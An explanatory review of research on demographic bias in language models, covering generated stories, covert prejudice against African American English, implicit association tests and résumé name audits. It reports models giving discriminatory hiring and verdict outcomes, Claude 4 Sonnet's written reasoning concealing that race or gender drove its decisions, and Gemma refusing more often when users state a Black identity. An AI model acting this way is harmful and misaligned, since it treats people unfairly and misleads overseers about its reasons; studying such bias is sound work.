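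Sameness matters in practice when researchers use a model in place of survey participants, which some try because it is cheaper than recruiting people. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) studied this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. When they asked models to answer as a member of a group, the answers tended to resemble what outsiders think of the group rather than what its members say. The answers also varied less than those of real people, which is what "flatten" means in the title. A transport agency that surveyed simulated wheelchair users might conclude that all wheelchair users want the same thing.

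### Newer models

The most recent evidence concerns age. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) is based on 594 stories from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. The prompts asked for a story for "an older adult", "a younger adult" or just "a person".

When the prompt gave no age, the median age of the main character was 30. Only 6% of main characters were between 40 and 59, well below that group's share of adults in most countries. Most of the stories did not state an age, so another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimated it from details such as career stage. Among the stories that did state an age, the median was also 30. The researchers checked the result with an association score like the one for word embeddings, but comparing whole stories with the "younger adult" and "older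 adult" stories. The average score was +0.043, a small lean towards youth, but stories leaned that way in 21 of the 22 topics.

Older characters got help from someone younger in about 55% of their stories and from people their own age in 8%. Sometimes the helper took over, as when a daughter decides to renovate her father's home for his safety. Still, older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The stereotyping was often friendly, as in the line about Margaret in the paper's title, which presents her ambition as surprising. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur, a fairly extreme case of the sameness that Lee and colleagues describe.

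Research on children's stories has focused on gender. Kristian Lum and colleagues (2024) found that models linked gender to occupation in bedtime stories. Sojib and colleagues also cite work by Finkley and colleagues on animal characters whose gender the prompt left open. When the models gave these animals a gender, it was disproportionately masculine.

Counting names can't show whether a story gets a local custom wrong. *Who is feared and who is protected?* (2026) describes how the *TALES* project (2025) had stories set in India reviewed by people who had lived in the cultures concerned and knew the languages. The reviewers found cultural mistakes in most of the stories.

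There are signs of improvement in how stories about Americans portray foreign characters. A subordinate foreign character appeared in 3.6% of the 250,000 power-laden stories from 2023, but in only 1.4% of GPT-4.1 Nano's stories, all of which were power-laden. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that little had changed, but they use a 2023 figure of 1.8%, which comes from dividing by all 500,000 stories, including the half that were power-neutral. Even the comparison with 3.6% is rough, because the new figure rests on 21 stories from one small model and the wording changed from "American" to "from the United States".

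Other differences remained even when a character from a poorer country had the dominant role. Phrases such as "mango tree" and "bustling market" were typical of GPT-4.1 Nano's stories about the Global Majority, while phrases such as "final exam" were typical of its stories about other countries. Nguyen and colleagues define the Global Majority as the members of the Group of 77, a bloc of mostly developing countries. None of these newer studies repeats the 2023 count of names and races on current models, so a ratio like the one for Juan may no longer hold.

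### Effects on readers

There is much less evidence about how these stories affect readers than about what they contain. Shieh and colleagues base their warnings partly on stereotype threat, the theory that people perform worse when something reminds them of a stereotype about their group, but they did not test it on anyone reading the stories. Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) likewise discuss the potential psychological harms of 150,000 classroom stories. Stereotype threat is in some doubt. Paulette Flore and colleagues (2018) tested it on more than 2,000 Dutch high-school students and found no overall effect on girls' mathematics scores. It is too early to say that stories about a struggling student named Maria lower the marks of students like her.

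Experiments show that generated text can change people's judgements in the short term. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), people made decisions open to gender stereotyping with the help of character descriptions from GPT-3.5. Depending on how the researchers prompted the model, the descriptions increased people's stereotyping, removed it or reversed it. Descriptions that challenged a stereotype worked better than unexplained recommendations. Generated text could therefore also reduce prejudice, though the experiments measured decisions within the task, not lasting attitudes.

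A participant in *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026), an interview study of disabled people, asked ChatGPT for captions for a youth conference she runs. The captions used slang that she thought would offend Black teenagers.

Generated characters have also been used to train officials who make decisions about real people. In October 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced it had completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviews with AI-generated refugees. If such characters are as uniform and helpless as many of those in the 2023 stories, officers might judge real asylum seekers by how well they fit the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues are concerned that such characters could reinforce ideas about which immigrants are worthy, but did not examine the pilot's characters or the officers' later decisions.

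## Judgements of people who write in African American English

Models read cover letters and emails from real people, whose writing can reveal their group even without a name. In African American English (AAE), for example, the "be" in "they be working late" means that they habitually work late. AAE makes up a tiny share of training text.

Listeners often judge speakers of African American English (AAE) by their dialect. In one experiment, people who heard a Black speaker give an alibi rated the speaker as less trustworthy, less educated and more criminal when the alibi was in AAE. In another, landlords in mostly white areas were less likely to offer appointments to callers who sounded Black or Chicano. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models make similar judgements.

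### Matched guise probing

Their method adapts the matched guise test, which sociolinguists have used since 1960. Participants hear the same message in two dialects and rate each speaker. Because the message doesn't change, a difference in the ratings reflects the participants' attitudes to people who speak each dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues call their language-model version matched guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE and a translation of each into mainstream English. For example, one tweet has "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation has "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", without mentioning race. They recorded the probability the model assigned to various next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", and compared the results for the two versions.

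A word's association score is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

score(word) = average over all pairs of ln[P(word after AAE text) / P(word after mainstream text)]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after one AAE tweet and 0.002 after its translation:

ln(0.004 / 0.002) ≈ 0.69

If the two probabilities are equal for a second pair, that pair scores zero and the average is about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the word more with AAE than with mainstream English, and a negative score means the reverse. The score is relative, so "lazy" can score highly even if it is an unlikely next word after either text.

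Real applicants rarely write the same thing in two dialects, so the researchers also compared 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. The results were similar. The study covered 12 versions of five models, all now obsolete: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Overt and covert stereotypes

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies published between 1933 and 1969 that asked students to pick the traits most typical of various ethnic groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues call a model's stereotype overt if it appears when the prompt names the group, and covert if it appears when only the dialect suggests the group. The preprint of their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives with the strongest associations:

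| Who gave the answer | Cue | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | Group named | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | Group named | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | Group named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | Group named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
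| GPT-4 | AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

A developer who asked GPT-4 about Black people would have seen only compliments. The same model associated AAE with five insults.

To check whether the models react badly to any unusual spelling or grammar, Hofmann and colleagues ran the test on Appalachian English and on text with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the result. They also tested eight features of AAE separately, including habitual "be", "finna" for the near future and "ain't". Each triggered the stereotypes to some degree, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

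Their best-known claim, that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment, rests on an uneven comparison. The Princeton studies asked people about a named group, while the covert test gave models tweets written in dialect. People might also judge the writers of those tweets more harshly than they would a named group. The experiment does show a large difference between the models' overt and covert answers.

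### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average association score was −0.046, meaning a typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after AAE text. The jobs most associated with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Those least associated with it, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Less prestigious jobs tended to be more strongly associated with AAE, but the strength of the association explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

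They also simulated criminal trials in which the defendant's only statement was one of the tweets. In the first, the model had to choose between "convicted" and "acquitted" for an unspecified crime. In the second, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model had to choose between a sentence of life or death. The researchers adjusted for how likely the model was to choose each word when the prompt contained no statement.

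| Outcome | AAE statement | Mainstream statement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The verdict test is unlike a real trial because the tweets had nothing to do with a crime and the models had to give a verdict without other evidence. Hofmann and colleagues left that evidence out deliberately, because it would have made the effect of dialect harder to isolate. The result is good evidence that the models associate AAE with guilt, but it doesn't show how many verdicts would change in real cases, where the facts might outweigh the dialect entirely. The occupation test is somewhat closer to real use, since some employers already use software to analyse applicants' social-media posts.

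### What human feedback changed

To see the effect of training on human feedback, a part of post-training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They scored each model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable):

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
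| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Difference | 1.37 | 2.08 |

The gap widened because the overt stereotypes became much more favourable while the covert ones hardly changed. The paper's discussion goes further and states that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, but the increase between these two models was not statistically significant. The evidence about model size is clearer. Larger models predicted AAE text better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert stereotypes were stronger.

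Hofmann and colleagues attribute the widening gap to what developers know to look for. The web contains plenty of open racism, but people recognise it, so developers filter it out of the training text and human judges give low ratings to outputs that contain it. Far fewer people notice prejudice against a dialect. The common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and mainstream English equally, so the model retains whatever it learned from, say, web pages that parody Black speech.

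GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are only one pair of models, and OpenAI controlled how both were made. For *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves. They applied several preference-learning methods to small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, mostly using a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Covert associations barely changed under any method, while overt ones changed more easily.

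This supports the claim that ordinary feedback training doesn't change covert stereotypes. It doesn't fully replicate the stereotypes, because Llama 3 associated AAE with both the most favourable and the most unfavourable traits, and mainstream English with neutral ones. The association between AAE and less prestigious jobs replicated better, appearing in nearly every model when the tweets in the two dialects differed in content.

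Barnhart and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into AAE and trained on the translations. The overall pattern persisted. But they adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the examples weren't about dialect prejudice. More extensive or better-targeted training might have more effect.

### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Models can pass a direct test of bias and fail an indirect one even when dialect isn't involved. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave GPT-4 some standard bias tests. One included questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the prompt didn't contain the answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

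They then used a word association test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. The model receives a shuffled list of pleasant and unpleasant words and writes either "black" or "white" after each. The bias score is:

(share of the "black" words that are unpleasant) + (share of the "white" words that are pleasant) − 1

In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score:

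8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1

The score would have been 0.5 if six of the eight words in each group had matched the stereotype, and zero if the words had been split evenly. Across eight post-trained models, bias was significant for 19 of 21 stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health. In a few cases the bias favoured a marginalised group; for example, the models associated gay people with more positive words.

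In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the White candidate as the executive. Its decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time.

Bai and colleagues found that the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the word association score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, and the two tasks used similar words, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The researchers acknowledge that this similarity may make the decision test less realistic.

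The word lists are also ambiguous, since "black" and "white" are colours as well as races. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave matched prompts to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In the explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed with a link between "black" and something negative, such as guilt or a weapon. In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself, so an unbiased model would score about 50%.

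| Test | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explicit agreement | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit pairing | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When the researchers replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's implicit score fell to 38.5%, a bias in favour of the Black names. When they made clear that the words referred to colours, the score was 93.6%, about the same as in the original test. This suggests the post-trained model treated "black" as a colour in the original test. Some of Bai and colleagues' most extreme results may therefore reflect associations with the colour rather than with people, although Bai and colleagues also found a smaller bias against African and Arab names.

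Sun and colleagues propose that safeguards against racist output work only when the model represents the subject as race. To test this in a smaller Llama model, they copied the internal activity for "black" and "white" from a prompt plainly about race into implicit prompts. The model's bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. A model that does not represent race when it reads AAE might not trigger the same safeguards, but the experiment did not use prompts written in dialect.

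The word test still finds bias in somewhat newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied it to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38, with race averaging highest at 0.61. Larger models such as DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o scored higher than a very small model.

### Nineteen models in 2026

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Törnberg tested 19 much newer models from nine organisations on AAE itself. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and the tests ran between January and March 2026. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in mainstream English, and an AAE version of each with the same content. The models answered yes-or-no questions about these texts, such as whether the tone was professional or the writer was hireable.

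The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the AAE texts minus the share for the mainstream ones. If a model called 90% of the mainstream texts professional, a gap of −0.774 would mean it called about 13% of the AAE texts professional.

| Judgement | Average gap | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 14 of 19 |
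| Intelligent | −0.179 | 11 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 9 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | 9 of 19 |

All 19 models rated the African American English (AAE) texts lower on hireability, though the gap was not statistically significant for five of them. Eighteen also rated AAE messages as more toxic, by an average of 0.091.

In a separate experiment, Törnberg put different first names into 211 short biographical texts. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 0.031, in line with several name-based hiring tests. But the models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 0.060, which an audit of hireability alone would have missed.

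The gap for professional tone is the largest but perhaps the least informative, because "professional" partly means "in the style that offices expect", and many employers expect mainstream English. A model that calls an AAE text unprofessional may be correctly predicting how those employers would react. Törnberg replies that AAE is a fully rule-governed variety, so nothing in the language justifies the lower rating. Both points can be true, and a firm that scores applicants on professional tone will enforce the office convention even for a warehouse job in which nobody writes to customers.

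This objection is weaker for hireability and weaker still for intelligence, which is a judgement about the person. If a job requires formal writing, a short writing test would check that skill directly. A self-introduction doesn't show whether the applicant can also write in mainstream English, as many AAE speakers do.

The size of the gaps may also depend on how Törnberg wrote the texts. He worked through a list of AAE features, including habitual "be", double negatives, missing forms of "is", and "gon'" for the future. Few people would use all of these in a job application, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of features strengthens the stereotypes. Some features, such as dropping the "g" in "working", are informal in most varieties of English, so the test may partly measure informality. Törnberg's gaps are therefore probably larger than those a typical AAE speaker's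 application would produce.

Automatically generated AAE can be worse. For their study of reward models, Mire and colleagues used translation rules that produced the sentence "It go against ma values to promote harmful and discriminatory ideas." *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared AAE written by three models with interviews and tweets by people, and found that the models' versions reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. If a researcher uses a model to write the AAE half of a test, the content may change along with the dialect.

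But constructed sentences can't fully explain the bias, because studies that use real tweets find bias in the same direction. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. People wrote both versions in each pair, but the makers of the dataset had picked tweets that a statistical model rated as AAE with 99.9% confidence. This probably favours tweets with many dialect features.

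### Comparing two texts at once

Kondapally and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. In one condition, the model rated a single tweet. In the other, it saw both versions together, much as a screening tool might compare two candidates. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average difference in rating / standard deviation of the differences

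By convention, an effect size (*d*) of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they rated the mainstream version as more articulate, with a *d* of 0.59 to 0.69. Most other effects were smaller. The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's average *d* rose by about 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

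In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, by contrast, side-by-side comparisons of names always ended in a tie, perhaps because the models recognised a fairness test. Models may not recognise a comparison of two dialects as a fairness test, but this is only a guess, because the studies used different tasks and models.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the model which tweet was in AAE. If models correct for race whenever a prompt makes it obvious, this should have reduced the gap. But the label widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in side-by-side comparisons, and reduced it for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama on single tweets.

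*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found a similar effect in German. It paired sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with their standard German equivalents. Every model tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions that reflected those associations. Describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than presenting text in dialect did. Bias against dialect speakers therefore isn't limited to AAE, although Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against dialects didn't explain their results.

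### Do models correct only the cues that auditors check?

Törnberg suggests that models treat names and dialect differently because bias based on names is easier to detect. An auditor who sees a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily on the same résumé will spot the problem at once. Dialect is harder to isolate and to recognise as a sign of race. Developers may therefore train models to avoid bias against Black names, perhaps so much that the models overcorrect, while doing almost nothing about dialect bias. Hofmann and colleagues give a similar account of human feedback.

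Sun and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their post-trained model leaned in favour of Black names but showed a strong bias against the ambiguous word "black". But they did not report how the base model treated names, so it is unclear whether post-training caused the difference. The studies that labelled the dialect suggest that even an explicit cue can go uncorrected if developers haven't trained for it. Developers have faced years of public criticism over how models treat race, but few would think to check what a model associates with "a speaker of Bavarian".

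Haq and Saldías compared the effects of dialect and stated identity more directly, though they tested how models answer users rather than how they judge them. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or mainstream English.

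Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who stated a Black identity than one who stated a White identity. Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety filters that react to explicit words, and describe dialect as a way round them. However, out of roughly 2,200 prompts for each profile, Gemma gave an evasive answer 630 times to the user who stated that he was Black, 116 times to the AAE user and 95 times to the mainstream English user with no profile. These counts suggest that evasion fell because the profile was left out, not because the user wrote in AAE.

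Most of these answers weren't safety refusals either, since only 38 of the 1,743 failures across all the profiles were outright policy refusals. The rest were replies such as requests for the full prompt. The experiment does show that stating a race can change a model's behaviour far more than a dialect cue does, and can make the service worse for Black users. But it tested only one short AAE instruction, so it is weak evidence about longer texts.

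Törnberg's data can't confirm his explanation. He tested only post-trained models, so he could not see whether post-training had changed their treatment of names, and he used different texts for names and dialect. A better test would use one set of applications, vary the applicant's name, stated race and dialect independently, and compare the same model's ratings before and after post-training. If Törnberg is right, post-training should shift the ratings in favour of Black names and stated Black identity while leaving the dialect penalty largely unchanged.

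The test would also need applications in informal mainstream English. If those received the same penalty as AAE, informality would explain the result better than race. Dunlap and McCoy's findings suggest that native speakers should write the AAE versions. The starting texts could be real documents, as in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which takes consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and has models rewrite each one in 36 versions that suggest writers of different ages, places, education and class. It instructs the models to preserve every fact.

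Another way to test whether the dialect penalty persists because developers overlook it is to train a model against it. Kondapally and colleagues did this on a small scale, training Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including intelligence. Results were also mixed when it compared tweets side by side. The penalty may have lasted because developers overlooked it, but it may remain even when they try to remove it.

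## Résumés that differ only in the applicant's name

Auditors have tested names more than any other identity cue, first on employers and now on language models. The 19 models Törnberg tested penalised African American English but rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. Experiments on human employers have usually found that employers favour White names.

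### Human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose first names that were much more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records, and dropped those that people in a street survey did not link to that race. Applicants with White names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and those with Black names got one for about every 15. A White name raised callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. A stronger résumé brought nearly 30% more callbacks to applicants with White names but helped those with Black names much less.

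To check whether employers were reacting to social class instead of race, the researchers looked up the average education of mothers who had chosen each name. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger test, with more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for distinctively Black names, which is 9% of the Black contact rate. The two rates must therefore have been about 23% and 25%:

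0.23 / 0.25 ≈ 0.92

The same selection-rate ratio for the 2004 experiment is about 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule, while the newer ratio would pass. However, the rule applies to single employers, and both ratios are averages across employers.

Companies differed a great deal. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could say with high confidence that 23 companies discriminated. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

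### Early audits of language models

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested their own company's model, Claude 2.0. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about job offers, loans, visas and other decisions, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts. Their discrimination score compares the log odds of a "yes" with those for a 60-year-old white man:

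score = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] for the group − ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] for the white man

If the white man's chance of a "yes" is 0.5, an applicant from a group with a score of +1 has a chance of 0.73. Women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups had positive scores when the prompt stated race and gender. The scores were much smaller when the prompt indicated race and gender only through a name, and the score for Black names was no longer statistically significant.

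Other early audits found penalties. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which can pick out the résumés most similar to a job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that White-associated names won 85% of the comparisons and Black men did worst. Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) had models write emails about hiring decisions and found that the models accepted White applicants more often than Hispanic ones. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) points out that acceptance rates varied across the study's 820 prompt templates. Gaebler and colleagues (2024), however, found moderate disparities in favour of women and minorities in assessments of applicants for teaching jobs.

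Race and gender can also interact. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had language models score about 361,000 résumés. Women, including Black women, got higher scores than men, while Black men got lower scores than other men. The gaps were only about 1% to 2%. An audit that grouped Black men and Black women together could have missed both effects.

### Adding details of a real employer

Most of these prompts contained little about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this affected the results. All their prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple prompts the models complied, and racial gaps in the open models were less than two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model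 to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

These additions produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The racial gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Because praise for diversity on Meta's careers page might explain the result for that company, the researchers deleted those phrases, and the gap was still about as large.

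The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not have eliminated the bias. The researchers tested résumés without names that listed an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or another college (Georgetown or Emory), and models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges.

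Other employer text can have the opposite effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advertisement and stated the candidate's group in the profile. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores that six small open models gave women. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. A firm could therefore unknowingly change the direction of a model's bias by rewriting an advertisement.

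### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave the same hiring task to fourteen models released over three years, which makes it the best evidence of change over time. Each model considered one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no". The table shows eight of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female ones.

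| Model | Release | Share of "yes" answers | White − Black (points) | Men − women (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
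| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

\* Not statistically significant. The share of "yes" answers is from the race test.

Only the oldest model favoured White names. Of the 13 later ones, seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them too weakly for the result to remain significant after correction for multiple tests, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

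The racial gap comes entirely from pairs in which the two names got different answers. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 0.021

Llama 3.1 8B accepted only the résumé with the Black name in 2,183 pairs and only the one with the White name in 1,460, so changing the name changed its decision in about 15% of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving an average gap of only three percentage points. But an applicant whom the model rejects under one name and would accept under another has still lost an interview for no good reason.

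GPT-3.5's gap was about the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the two are not equally serious. The employers contacted 24% of applicants and GPT-3.5 output "yes" for 91%, so its gap was much smaller relative to the number of applicants who succeeded, but larger relative to the number who failed. GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10% of the Black names and 8% of the White ones.

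The evidence of a reversal between 2023 and 2024 is weaker than the table suggests because it rests on one 2023 model. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured non-white people when the prompt stated their race, so the developer may matter as much as the year. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that changes in post-training caused the reversal, but it tested only finished models. Its prompts also gave the job's title, firm and location but did not describe the work, so the models had little information for judging suitability.

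*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, found a similar preference for women. Rozado had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, loans, university places and other benefits. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped, so neither gender had better qualifications overall. The models chose women 56.4% of the time. When the person chosen would face a bad outcome, such as a layoff or an eviction, they chose men 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were extremely small for benefits, and they disappeared when the documents included names but did not state ethnicity.

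### Why audits disagree

One possible reason is the form of the question. Lukk (2026) found that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and emergency triage. Their five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. With four group comparisons in each case, that made 36 planned tests:

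3 areas × 4 comparisons × 3 formats = 36

Even if no model treated any group differently, about two of the 36 results would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. None remained significant after correcting for this, and the reversal did not appear.

Black names still got hiring ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk had reported. The difference in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, and its confidence interval excluded gaps of more than half a percentage point in either direction. That difference is smaller than many of the gaps in the fourteen-model audit, even though the two studies had one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk found.

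An audit can also create a gap by accident. In one of their checks, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and seemed to find a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but those names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01 points.

The order of candidates is another source of error, because many models prefer whoever is listed first. In Rozado's experiments, when models chose who should receive a benefit, they picked the first person listed 57.2% of the time, slightly more often than they picked women. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

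The order effect was much stronger in an Amazon benchmark presented in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026). Its questions described two equally qualified people and stated outright that one was from a dominant group, usually a white man, and the other from a marginalised group. In the hiring questions, the model had to pick one. Choosing the dominant-group candidate scored +1 and choosing the other scored −1. The researchers then repeated the test with the candidates in reverse order.

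For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the preference for the first candidate was worth 0.80 on this scale, and the preference for the marginalised candidate was worth 0.11. If an audit always listed the dominant-group candidate first, it would find a bias in that candidate's favour:

0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69

The model's demographic preference actually ran the other way. All six models in the benchmark showed this combination in hiring, to differing degrees.

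Bhargava and colleagues focused mainly on the difference between predicting a decision and making one. In one example, two candidates for a technician's job differed only in race. When asked who was likely to get the interview, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the white candidate and cited documented discrimination. When asked who should get it, it chose the marginalised candidate. The first answer may accurately describe employers, so it would be wrong to count it as discrimination by the model. GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates as equal both times.

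The benchmark measures how well a model separates the two tasks by comparing how often it treats the candidates equally in each:

separation = share of equal answers when deciding − share of equal answers when predicting

Averaged over six areas of life, Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.12 (0.15 − 0.03) in hiring, where a tie meant disobeying the prompt's instruction to select one candidate.

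Some audits blur this distinction. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for the probability that a client would hire a freelancer, which a model could answer by judging the freelancer or by guessing how prejudiced the client might be. They found very little average difference between European and Arabic names, or between men's and women's. But skills and experience changed the score by different amounts depending on the group, which a test comparing only average scores would miss. Better résumés had similarly helped White applicants more in 2004.

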